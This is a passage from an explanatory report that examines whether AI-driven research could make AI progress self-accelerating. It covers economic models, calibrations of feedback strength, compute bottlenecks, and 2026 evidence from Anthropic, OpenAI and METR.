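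A more direct test is to suppose that the world had infinite software today, as in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a Princeton talk by Jones and his co-author Christopher Tonetti. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of output. By the formula above, making that share of the work free would multiply income by 1/0.98, leaving people about 2 per cent richer.

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the engine, the semiconductor and the internet. Jones says each of these inventions may only have kept growth from slowing. In the most pessimistic case, AI would do the same and not speed up growth at all. He thinks this is possible but not the most likely outcome.

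Jones's own view, which people on both sides tend to misreport, is that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly!" *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) presents a model in which automation leads to new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation, with weak links in both. The model is fitted to American data, which show machines improving at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same kind of task. In the simulations, growth accelerates over about 75 years. In an earlier draft, output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. According to the March 2026 draft, its numbers may change.

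In Jones's model, weak links delay the acceleration until machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks, so a loop with weak links may still reach the threshold. But over the next twenty years, a long enough delay would have much the same effect as never reaching it.

The length of the delay depends heavily on assumptions about automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones by an investor who heard him speak, notes that growth in Jones's fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. He also questions whether the set of tasks is fixed. This objection is fair for research, because people can sometimes drop a slow step and reach the same result another way, for example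 by replacing a large experiment with several small ones.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to the weight economists give such bottlenecks. The two sides differ less in their mathematics than in their forecasts, and the same equations can produce either result.

### The race between automation and bottlenecks

The ceiling of 5 in the example applies only while AI's share of the work stays at 80 per cent. It rises to 10 if the share reaches 90 per cent, and to 20 at 95 per cent. Davidson and colleagues rely on this rising ceiling when they reply that weak links do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

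The research equation shows how fast that would have to be. Let $h$ be the share of research tasks that only people can do, and suppose that AI does all the other tasks in abundance while a fixed number of researchers move to the ones that are left. The most research they can support is then proportional to

$$h^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ is Tadepalli's measure, between 0 and 1, of how easily one task makes up for another. At $\sigma = 0$ no trade-off is possible, and a human share of 20 per cent gives the familiar ceiling of 5. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the same human share gives a ceiling of 25. Weak links can thus be real and still leave a great deal of room.

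Ideas meanwhile get harder to find. To keep progress from slowing, research effort has to rise by $1/r$ per cent for every 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency, where $r$ is the research return. The human share supplies that extra effort only by shrinking, so progress accelerates if

$$\text{rate at which } h \text{ falls} \;>\; \frac{1-\sigma}{r} \times \text{growth rate of } A$$

This restates Tadepalli's condition for capability, $r_C > 1$, as a requirement that automation advance faster than harder ideas and scarce human work use up its benefits.

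Suppose $r$ is 1 and efficiency triples every year, roughly the pace Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent years. With no trade-off between tasks, the human share has to fall by two thirds every year just to hold that pace, from 20 per cent to 6.7, then 2.2, then 0.7. At $\sigma = 0.5$ it can fall more slowly, from 20 per cent to 11.5, then 6.7, then 3.8. In either case, progress accelerates only if the share falls faster than this.

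Self-sustaining acceleration depends on the proportion of the remaining tasks that AI takes over, not the number. Cutting the human share from 2.2 to 0.7 per cent means automating only 1.5 per cent of all research tasks, but these are tasks that every earlier model failed to do. If they include judging which results to trust, or deciding what the laboratory should work on, each one may take as long to automate as dozens of the easy ones did. Automation would then be too slow to sustain the acceleration, even though AI already did most of the work.

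However, the last tasks may be automated at about the same time. An AI that could learn a new job as a person does would not need a separate breakthrough for each job, and $h$ could drop from a few per cent to almost nothing within one generation of models. The record of past automation is a poor guide to this because it consists of machines built for particular tasks. Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to that record, which is a large part of why the acceleration in it is so slow.

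The race also requires enough chips to run AI on a growing range of tasks and to run experiments, which may still be needed even if AI does the thinking.

Even if a few research tasks can never be automated, research could still become much faster before the acceleration ends. If 1 per cent of research must always remain with people, research can become at most 100 times as fast as before at $\sigma = 0$, or 10,000 times at $\sigma = 0.5$.

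### More output without more progress

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously without a matching increase in progress. If producing papers was never what held science back, tools that produce them faster won't help much. They may even slow progress by giving scientists more to read and check.

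This doubt applies less to AI research than to most fields. A laboratory can test a new training method by running it, and a method that reaches the same result with half the computing power is an improvement whether or not it is published. The doubt is stronger when there is no quick test, as with a new research direction that may take years to produce results. If a laboratory's AI produced a thousand plausible proposals a day, the laboratory would still need a way to choose among them.

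### Low-hanging apples

The weak-link argument is about tasks that AI can't do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) is instead about discoveries that AI can't reach. It treats possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. A person can eventually find apples at any height. An AI agent (a system that works on its own over many steps) picks faster and more cheaply but reaches only the lower branches.

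If $z$ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share still on the tree after an amount $x$ of human searching and $y$ of agent searching is

$$z\,e^{-x-y} + (1-z)\,e^{-x}$$

Both amounts are scaled so that one unit of either finds the same fraction of the apples its searcher can reach. Only the left term depends on agent effort. Once $y$ is large, that term vanishes and further agent work achieves nothing.

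Suppose the agent can reach 60 per cent of the apples and people need a year to halve the number remaining. The agent quickly picks those apples, which would have taken people about 16 months. After that, people still halve what is left once a year, so they stay about 16 months ahead but work no faster. A laboratory that runs a second copy of the agent gains very little, because the second copy looks for the apples that the first has already picked. In the software explosion that Forethought describes, by contrast, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research labour.

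Cunningham and Shetty find the pattern in several places. In one case, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on his code for training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by roughly 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed all of them, but many adjusted numerical settings, and he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

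Human and AI contributions have differed in depth in a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's quality as fast as possible. Since May 2024, participants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21 per cent, and developers of far larger models have since adopted the method. Two of the steps that AI systems helped to find cut the time by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, using standard techniques such as replacing slow code with faster library functions.

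The size of an agent's contribution is less clear. Cunningham and Shetty put it at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another, both as of March 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, and the theory predicts that each will find improvements earlier models could not. The evidence from the spring shows that agents ran out of improvements on particular problems, but it can't establish how many more the next model will find.

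That number determines whether the loop sustains itself. In AI research, picking apples extends the robot's reach, since better algorithms make the next agent more capable. Suppose one extra unit of reach exposes $d$ new apples, and each apple adds $b$ units to the next agent's reach. If $db$ is below 1, the gains shrink and the agents' reach levels off, but if $db$ is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, with no human help. Cunningham and Shetty state the same condition for self-sustaining growth in terms of the length of task an agent can complete. Each doubling of that length has to improve research enough to cause more than one doubling in the next generation.

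The apple-picking model is therefore compatible with an explosion, and its builders say so. They call the version with feedback a proof of concept, and nobody has measured how densely the apples, or possible improvements, are distributed. The model also leaves out two effects that would speed up progress. AI helps people find improvements as well as finding them by itself, and a deep human discovery such as Muon often exposes easy improvements that agents can then make. Because new models arrive every few months, the separate jumps may look like steady progress.

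Cunningham and colleagues describe a related way for acceleration to begin and then stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, a 1 per cent improvement in that process reduces the total computing needed by 0.5 per cent. Once the process needs only a tenth as much computing as before, it accounts for only 9 per cent of the total, and the same 1 per cent improvement saves less than 0.1 per cent. A loop that began above the threshold can therefore fall well below it, even though the AI is still as good at improving that process. They call the result a growth spurt. The acceleration resumes only if AI learns to improve the other process too.

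### A speed-up that happens once

None of these arguments rules out a large jump. Suppose AI reaches the ceiling in the first example, making research five times as fast, and then speeds it up no further. Suppose also that efficiency was tripling every year before the jump, that staff and computing power keep growing as before, that $r$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, and that nothing else changes. The research equation then gives the following gains in efficiency since the jump.

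| Time since the jump | Without AI's help | With research five times as fast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 times | 11 times | 3.7 |
| 2 years | 9 times | 41 times | 4.6 |
| 3 years | 27 times | 131 times | 4.9 |

In the first year the laboratory makes a little over two years' worth of ordinary progress. By the third year efficiency grows only 3.2-fold a year, barely faster than before, because the researchers have reached harder problems sooner. The ratio levels off at 5, which the laboratory would have reached anyway about a year and a half later.

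Without self-sustaining acceleration, a laboratory's lead shrinks once its rivals get the same speed-up. If a rival gets the same fivefold speed-up a year later, the first laboratory's algorithms are 3.7 times as efficient as the rival's at that point, but only about 1.2 times as efficient after another year, because the rival is still working through the easier problems. Above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a lead of a few months can keep growing, so governments have far more reason to worry about one company pulling away from the rest.

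Two years of progress in one could still be very disruptive. Employers, regulators and security teams would have half the usual time to adjust to each new level of capability, and a later slowdown would do little to help people who had already lost their jobs. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, even though he thinks the change will take decades.

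He also points out that weak links may bring AI's dangers forward while holding back its benefits. A chain is useful only when every link holds, so an attacker needs to break just one. AI that is superhuman at software engineering but mediocre at everything else would not run an economy or a laboratory, though it could help someone break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

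## How strong the feedback is, as measured so far

Nobody has directly measured whether the software loop is already above its threshold. The most complete estimate, the September 2026 calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, puts the loop at about three fifths of the strength needed to reach it. But replacing just one of the calibration's inputs with another credible estimate raises the result above the threshold.

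### The 15 per cent threshold

The calibration measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number. Across the models that Epoch AI tracks, doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much. One more point then takes about 15 per cent more efficiency. (Percentages per point are logarithmic here, so small ones mean what they usually do and larger ones are slightly understated.)

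Write $u$ for the proportional rise in research effort that one more index point brings. Progress accelerates without outside help if

$$6.5 \times r \times u > 1$$

The 6.5 is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, where capability is the exponential of the index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. The ratio of the two growth rates, $r$, is therefore 1, which is within the range that Eth and Davidson consider reasonable. To meet the condition, $u$ must then be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

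A laboratory that gains a point by making its algorithms 15 per cent more efficient has also used up some of the easier ideas. At $r = 1$, it needs 15 per cent more research effort to keep improving at the same pace, so the loop sustains itself only if the better model supplies that extra effort.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would be at its threshold if switching to it made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues have no direct comparison of the two models, so they use a longer span. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported a fourfold uplift, which is about 9 per cent a point if spread evenly over the 16 points. Reaching 15 per cent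 a point would have taken about a twelvefold uplift.

An average over 16 points can hide a steep recent rise. If Claude's entire effect had come in the last 8 points, the figure for those points would be 17 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also outline another way to estimate $u$, which suggests a much lower value. In data from 2023, one more index point has about the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of an AI researcher. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes on running those copies, which no laboratory publishes. If it were a tenth, $u$ would be 1.5 to 3 per cent. Even using the 30 per cent figure, a laboratory would have to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers for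 $u$ to reach 15 per cent. However, the data predate today's coding agents and come from two studies with different tasks and models.

Earlier work mostly asked the narrower question of whether software progress accelerates when its only feedback is that existing software helps people write more software. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that find it does not, including a 2024 survey of estimation methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

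### How fast algorithms improve

The least certain input is the estimate that efficiency triples each year. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study it comes from, now thinks it is too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, $r$ rises to $\ln 10/\ln 3$, or about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. This result is calculated from the two sources' figures and is not presented as a finding in either. The table shows the results for other growth rates, with research effort still tripling every year.

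| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Threshold per index point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% | 19 times |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 12 times |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% | 4.5 times |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2 times |
| 20 times | 2.7 | 6% | 2.5 times |
| 60 times | 3.7 | 4% | 1.9 times |

For a fourfold uplift, the answer changes at about sevenfold growth a year. Every rate in the table has some support. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports several well-known estimates close to threefold or fourfold a year, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The top value is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly the training needed for a given capability falls, which includes cheap models catching up with expensive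 ones. Developers can train a small model on a larger one's output, which may account for some of the speed.

The estimates vary so much because the data are poor. One method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least training, and draw a line through them, but there are often only a handful. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training, which would imply an implausible 240-million-fold improvement a year. Another method is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho did this in an earlier paper, assuming that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a co-author of the calibration, has argued that this assumption could make Ho's growth rates up to nine times too high. Public data on the later stages of training are too scarce for any method to cover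 them properly.

It is also unclear how much of the measured gain comes from research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the key innovations in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Many of the remaining gains appear only in larger training runs. Ho describes one of their comparisons, in which the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times as large.

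Some of the growth in measured efficiency therefore came from building bigger models, and that part would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues take a rate of 2.5 times a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones, from the same study. At 1.5, $r$ would be about 0.4 and the threshold would be above 40 per cent. Ho considers a software explosion less likely than he did, though not impossible, after weighing faster progress against its dependence on scale.

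The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they don't know how much of research spending such coding accounts for. If it accounted for 5 per cent, an invented figure, research effort would be growing about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and the threshold would rise from 15 to 21 per cent.

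Dividing one growth rate by the other also works only when progress is steady. From the research equation,

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_E} + \frac{\text{growth rate of } g_A}{\beta\, g_E}$$

where $g_A$ and $g_E$ are the growth rates of efficiency and effort. When progress is speeding up, the second term is positive and the simple ratio gives too low an $r$. If the pace of progress doubled in a year, with $\beta$ at 1 and effort tripling, the ratio would understate $r$ by about 0.6. The calibration is therefore least reliable in the period when people most want to use it.

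### How much AI helps, by people's own account

The fourfold uplift estimate is probably too high. A May review by METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Cunningham and colleagues also say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

People asked about productivity tend to think about speed, which can overstate the benefit of AI because AI also changes which tasks they do. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but would not have built it at all without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026, how much AI increased both the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value,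 depending on how METR phrased the question. The median respondent also estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

If the true uplift over the 16 points was 2 instead of 4, $u$ is about 4 per cent, which is below the threshold even if efficiency grows tenfold a year. Combining a lower estimate of uplift with a higher estimate of efficiency growth therefore does not change the conclusion.

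Even the value figures may be too high. In METR's experiment of early 2025, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so people with strong views may also be over-represented in the sample.

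Experiments should be more reliable, but they are becoming harder to run. The newer experiment that METR (2026) described in February lost developers who refused to work without AI, and it paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which changed who took part. The timings were also unreliable for people who ran several agents at once. A separate analysis by METR (2026) estimated from work records that seven of its technical staff finished the tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 1.5 to 13 times faster than they would have without it. The analysis treats these figures as a rough upper limit and puts the real productivity gain much lower.

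All of these numbers need a further adjustment, because the calibration is based on the rise in total research effort, which includes computing power as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has an elasticity of one third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6, and $u$ falls from 9 per cent to 3.

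### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the threshold differently. He asks whether a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller one in the next generation of models, much as epidemiologists ask how many people each patient infects. His reproduction number is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\text{gain} \times \text{share passed on}}{\text{hardening}}$$

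The gain is how much the improvement would raise research productivity if the laboratory could use all of it. The share passed on is the part that remains after review, testing and integration into the next model. Hardening is how much more difficult the improvement makes further progress. Small improvements grow from one generation to the next if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. When AI does all the research and none of the improvement is lost in review, testing or integration, $\mathcal{R}$ equals $r$.

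It is useful to separate out the share passed on because a laboratory can change it without a more capable model. If, to use invented numbers, the gain is 2, the hardening is 1.25 and the share passed on is 50 per cent, then $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.8. If faster code review raised the share to 70 per cent, $\mathcal{R}$ would be 1.12. Code review may be a real constraint, since The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

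The overall pace of research cancels out of $\mathcal{R}$, so neither fast nor slow progress proves which side of the threshold a loop is on. Suppose $\mathcal{R}$ were 1.1, improvements took six months to feed back and research was getting harder at a rate of 100 per cent a year. A small lead over the previous path would then grow by about 6.5 per cent a year and take more than a decade to double, which is too slow for any benchmark to detect.

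In one of Burtsev's simulations, $\mathcal{R}$ rises slightly above 1 and falls back before AI reaches general human competence. AI still reaches that level in 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback. No one has measured the strength of the feedback or the rate of hardening, so he chose values to illustrate different outcomes, and the resulting dates are not forecasts.

His model also suggests that measuring one laboratory at a time could give the wrong answer, because laboratories learn from one another, hire each other's staff and use the same tools. If two similar laboratories each have an $\mathcal{R}$ of 0.8 from their own work and each receives another 0.3 from the other's improvements, neither would sustain acceleration alone, but together they have an $\mathcal{R}$ of 1.1. Evidence that Anthropic is below the threshold would therefore not show that the industry as a whole is below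 it.

### What the laboratories report

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic measured this. Anthropic used a scale proposed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely by itself. "Leading" means AL4, where AI does most of a task from general instructions and people only supervise. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

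In February, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work. By August, it was at least collaborating on more than 90 per cent, but none of the work had reached AL5.

The speed at which a share of tasks changes has some bearing on whether automation can outpace bottlenecks, although the share itself doesn't measure loop strength. The share that Claude does not lead fell from more than 99 per cent to 74 per cent in six months, a rate of about 45 per cent a year. With $r$ at 1 and efficiency tripling, the human share has to fall by two thirds a year if tasks can't replace one another at all, or by 42 per cent at $\sigma = 0.5$. Taken at face value, these figures put automation at Anthropic somewhere near the required speed. That reading is generous, because people still supervise the tasks that Claude leads and can become a bottleneck there too. It also relies on Claude's judgement of its own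 work.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* has outside data on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which Codex contributors merged very high-effort code rose from about 2 per cent to about 8 per cent in a year. These figures show that AI helps people write more code, but they don't measure how much that code improves the next model.

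Research judgement is closer to what the feedback loop depends on. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, its 2025 models made the better choice half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that AI generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but seldom solved complex debugging problems.

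METR also tested how far spending more on agents helps by giving them a contest task, training a small language model as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars a run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. On this task, at least, adding more AI labour was a poor substitute for using better AI.

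The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying that it is making strong progress towards its target of a more capable system, an AI researcher, by March 2028. Whether AI progress would then accelerate still depends on $r$.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

The newest evidence appeared on 5 November 2026, after the calibration. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and that it attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous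 work will soon matter more.

Few people expected this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the METR team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that, with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. The internal models since then make this argument much harder to maintain.

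A doubled pace does not show that the loop is above its threshold, because feedback also speeds up a loop below the threshold, by a factor of $1/(1-s)$. If the old pace included no feedback and AI caused the whole speed-up, $s$ would be about 0.47. If AI caused only half of it, $s$ would be about 0.24. Both values are well below 1, but the formula applies only once growth has settled. A loop that crossed its threshold a year ago might also have no more than doubled its pace by now.

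The other inputs changed too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but it remains unclear how much is due to running far more AI researchers. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows how quickly a laboratory can move chips to that purpose. This speeds up research, but it can't continue for long without new chips, because the laboratory will run out of existing ones to move.

Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A 12-fold uplift over the calibration's 16 points would have just reached the 15 per cent threshold, but the newer model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8. The recent doubling is a better test, and it would meet the threshold if the internal model were no more than about 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5.

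However, the pace of progress suggests that these reports greatly exaggerate the effect on research. If a 12-fold gain in personal productivity makes progress only 1.9 times as fast, the elasticity of progress to productivity is about a quarter. This comparison is rough, because the 12-fold gain is for the end of the year and the 1.9 is for the whole year. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier estimate that labour accounts for about a third of research inputs, if the reported gains are somewhat exaggerated.

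Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it warns that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead, but Mowshowitz points out that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts Anthropic redacted. The case for continued acceleration depends on that analysis.

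METR and Anthropic also disagree about Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but says they may already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further and believes Anthropic has now crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". These thresholds concern the speed of progress, so a feedback loop could cross one without being able to sustain itself. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts many of METR's conclusions. He says AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

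On the evidence up to November 2026, the software loop is more likely below its threshold than above it, although estimates using the most favourable inputs put it above. The loop seems to be getting closer to the threshold.

### Measurements that would decide it

The missing figure is $u$, the extra research effort that a better model brings. Most studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, but the threshold depends on the difference between one model and the next. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial to measure that difference. A laboratory could give some teams the new model and let others keep the old one for a few months, then compare how much each group improved the training process.

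A one-point gap between models would be too small, since few experiments could distinguish 15 per cent from 9 per cent. If the models were five points apart, teams with the better model would get about 2.2 times as much done at the threshold, compared with 1.5 times at the rate in the calibration. That difference should be visible even in noisy data.

The laboratories could supply the other inputs from their accounts. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models since 2024, which would narrow the estimates of efficiency growth, and for how laboratories divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. As a cheaper substitute for experiments, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. METR also recommends asking managers, who may judge their staff's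 gains more accurately than the staff do. Burtsev also asks for the share of AI's contributions that reach the next model and how much laboratories gain from one another.

Laboratories would have to repeat these measurements with each generation of models because, as Ord argues, a local measurement cannot establish an explosion. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed. It would be especially useful to include the share of research spending that goes on running Claude, which the company could publish without describing any training methods.

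## Whether limited computing power or data would halt software progress

The evidence on how strongly AI progress feeds back on itself comes from years in which laboratories kept adding chips. In a software loop, however, AI would supply more and more research labour while the computing power for experiments stayed the same, and people disagree about how much that labour could achieve. Data might also limit progress, because AI learns from text, demonstrations and exercises that so far come mostly from people.

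### Thinking in place of experiments

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and one experiment in 100 produces a useful improvement. AI then multiplies the laboratory's research labour a thousandfold.

With that much labour, the laboratory might need far less computing power for each discovery. Its AI researchers could predict which nine ideas in ten will fail, and design tests for the rest that need a tenth of the computing power. The same chips would then yield 100 improvements a month instead of one. But perhaps any conclusive test of an idea needs all the chips for a month. In that case the laboratory would get one answer a month, however many ideas it has and however good its researchers are.

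When thinking can replace experiments, economists call labour and computing power substitutes. When neither is much use without the other, they call them complements, and the scarce one sets a ceiling, as human tasks do in the weak-link argument. The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, of 1. (Tadepalli uses the same measure for research tasks, but he leaves experimental and training compute to future research, so his conditions don't settle this question.)

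A standard formula shows what is at stake. Let $K$ be experimental compute and $L$ research labour, both equal to 1 today and equally important. The pace of research, before allowing for harder ideas, is

$$\left(\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The table holds $K$ at 1 and lets labour grow.

| Research labour | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
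|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 times as fast | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | unlimited |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case means for the software loop. If $\sigma$ is above 1, progress accelerates under the usual condition that the research return $r$ exceeds 1. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, labour accounts for only part of research effort, so $r$ has to exceed a higher threshold, which is 2 with equal weights. If $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling and ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows. It could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find, and then human researchers would have been enough to set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

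### What four laboratories bought

To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If $\sigma$ were 2, each 1 per cent fall in that relative price would lead companies to use 2 per cent more computing power per researcher. If $\sigma$ were zero, that ratio would not change.

The data contain 27 observations, one per company per year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and computing prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used.

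Using raw computing power as the measure of computing, Whitfill and Wu estimated its elasticity of substitution with labour at 2.58. Companies bought far more computing per researcher as it got cheaper, as they would if the two were substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then measured computing by the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for the experiments instead of relying more on labour, and the estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that experiments and labour are perfect complements.

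The two estimates support opposite conclusions about the software loop, and both are hard to trust. Adding the size of the largest models to the calculation changed the estimate based on raw computing power, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. The frontier-experiment estimate has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, so the data cannot show whether companies ran fewer of them as they became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

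Whitfill and Wu also repeated the calculation with fewer years, with DeepMind alone and with other ways of measuring prices, and they describe the results as qualitatively similar. But one of these checks, which calculates computing prices differently, lowers the raw-computing estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 but too close to it to tell the difference. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, now call the findings inconclusive.

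### Where the research chips go

The one-third figure came from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, which listed $3 billion for computing "to train models" and $1 billion for research computing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that it isn't entirely clear what that division means.

Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released from spring 2024 to spring 2025 together cost about $500 million, out of roughly $5 billion spent on all research and development computing. The other 90 per cent went on experiments, synthetic data (training material that AI generates), basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

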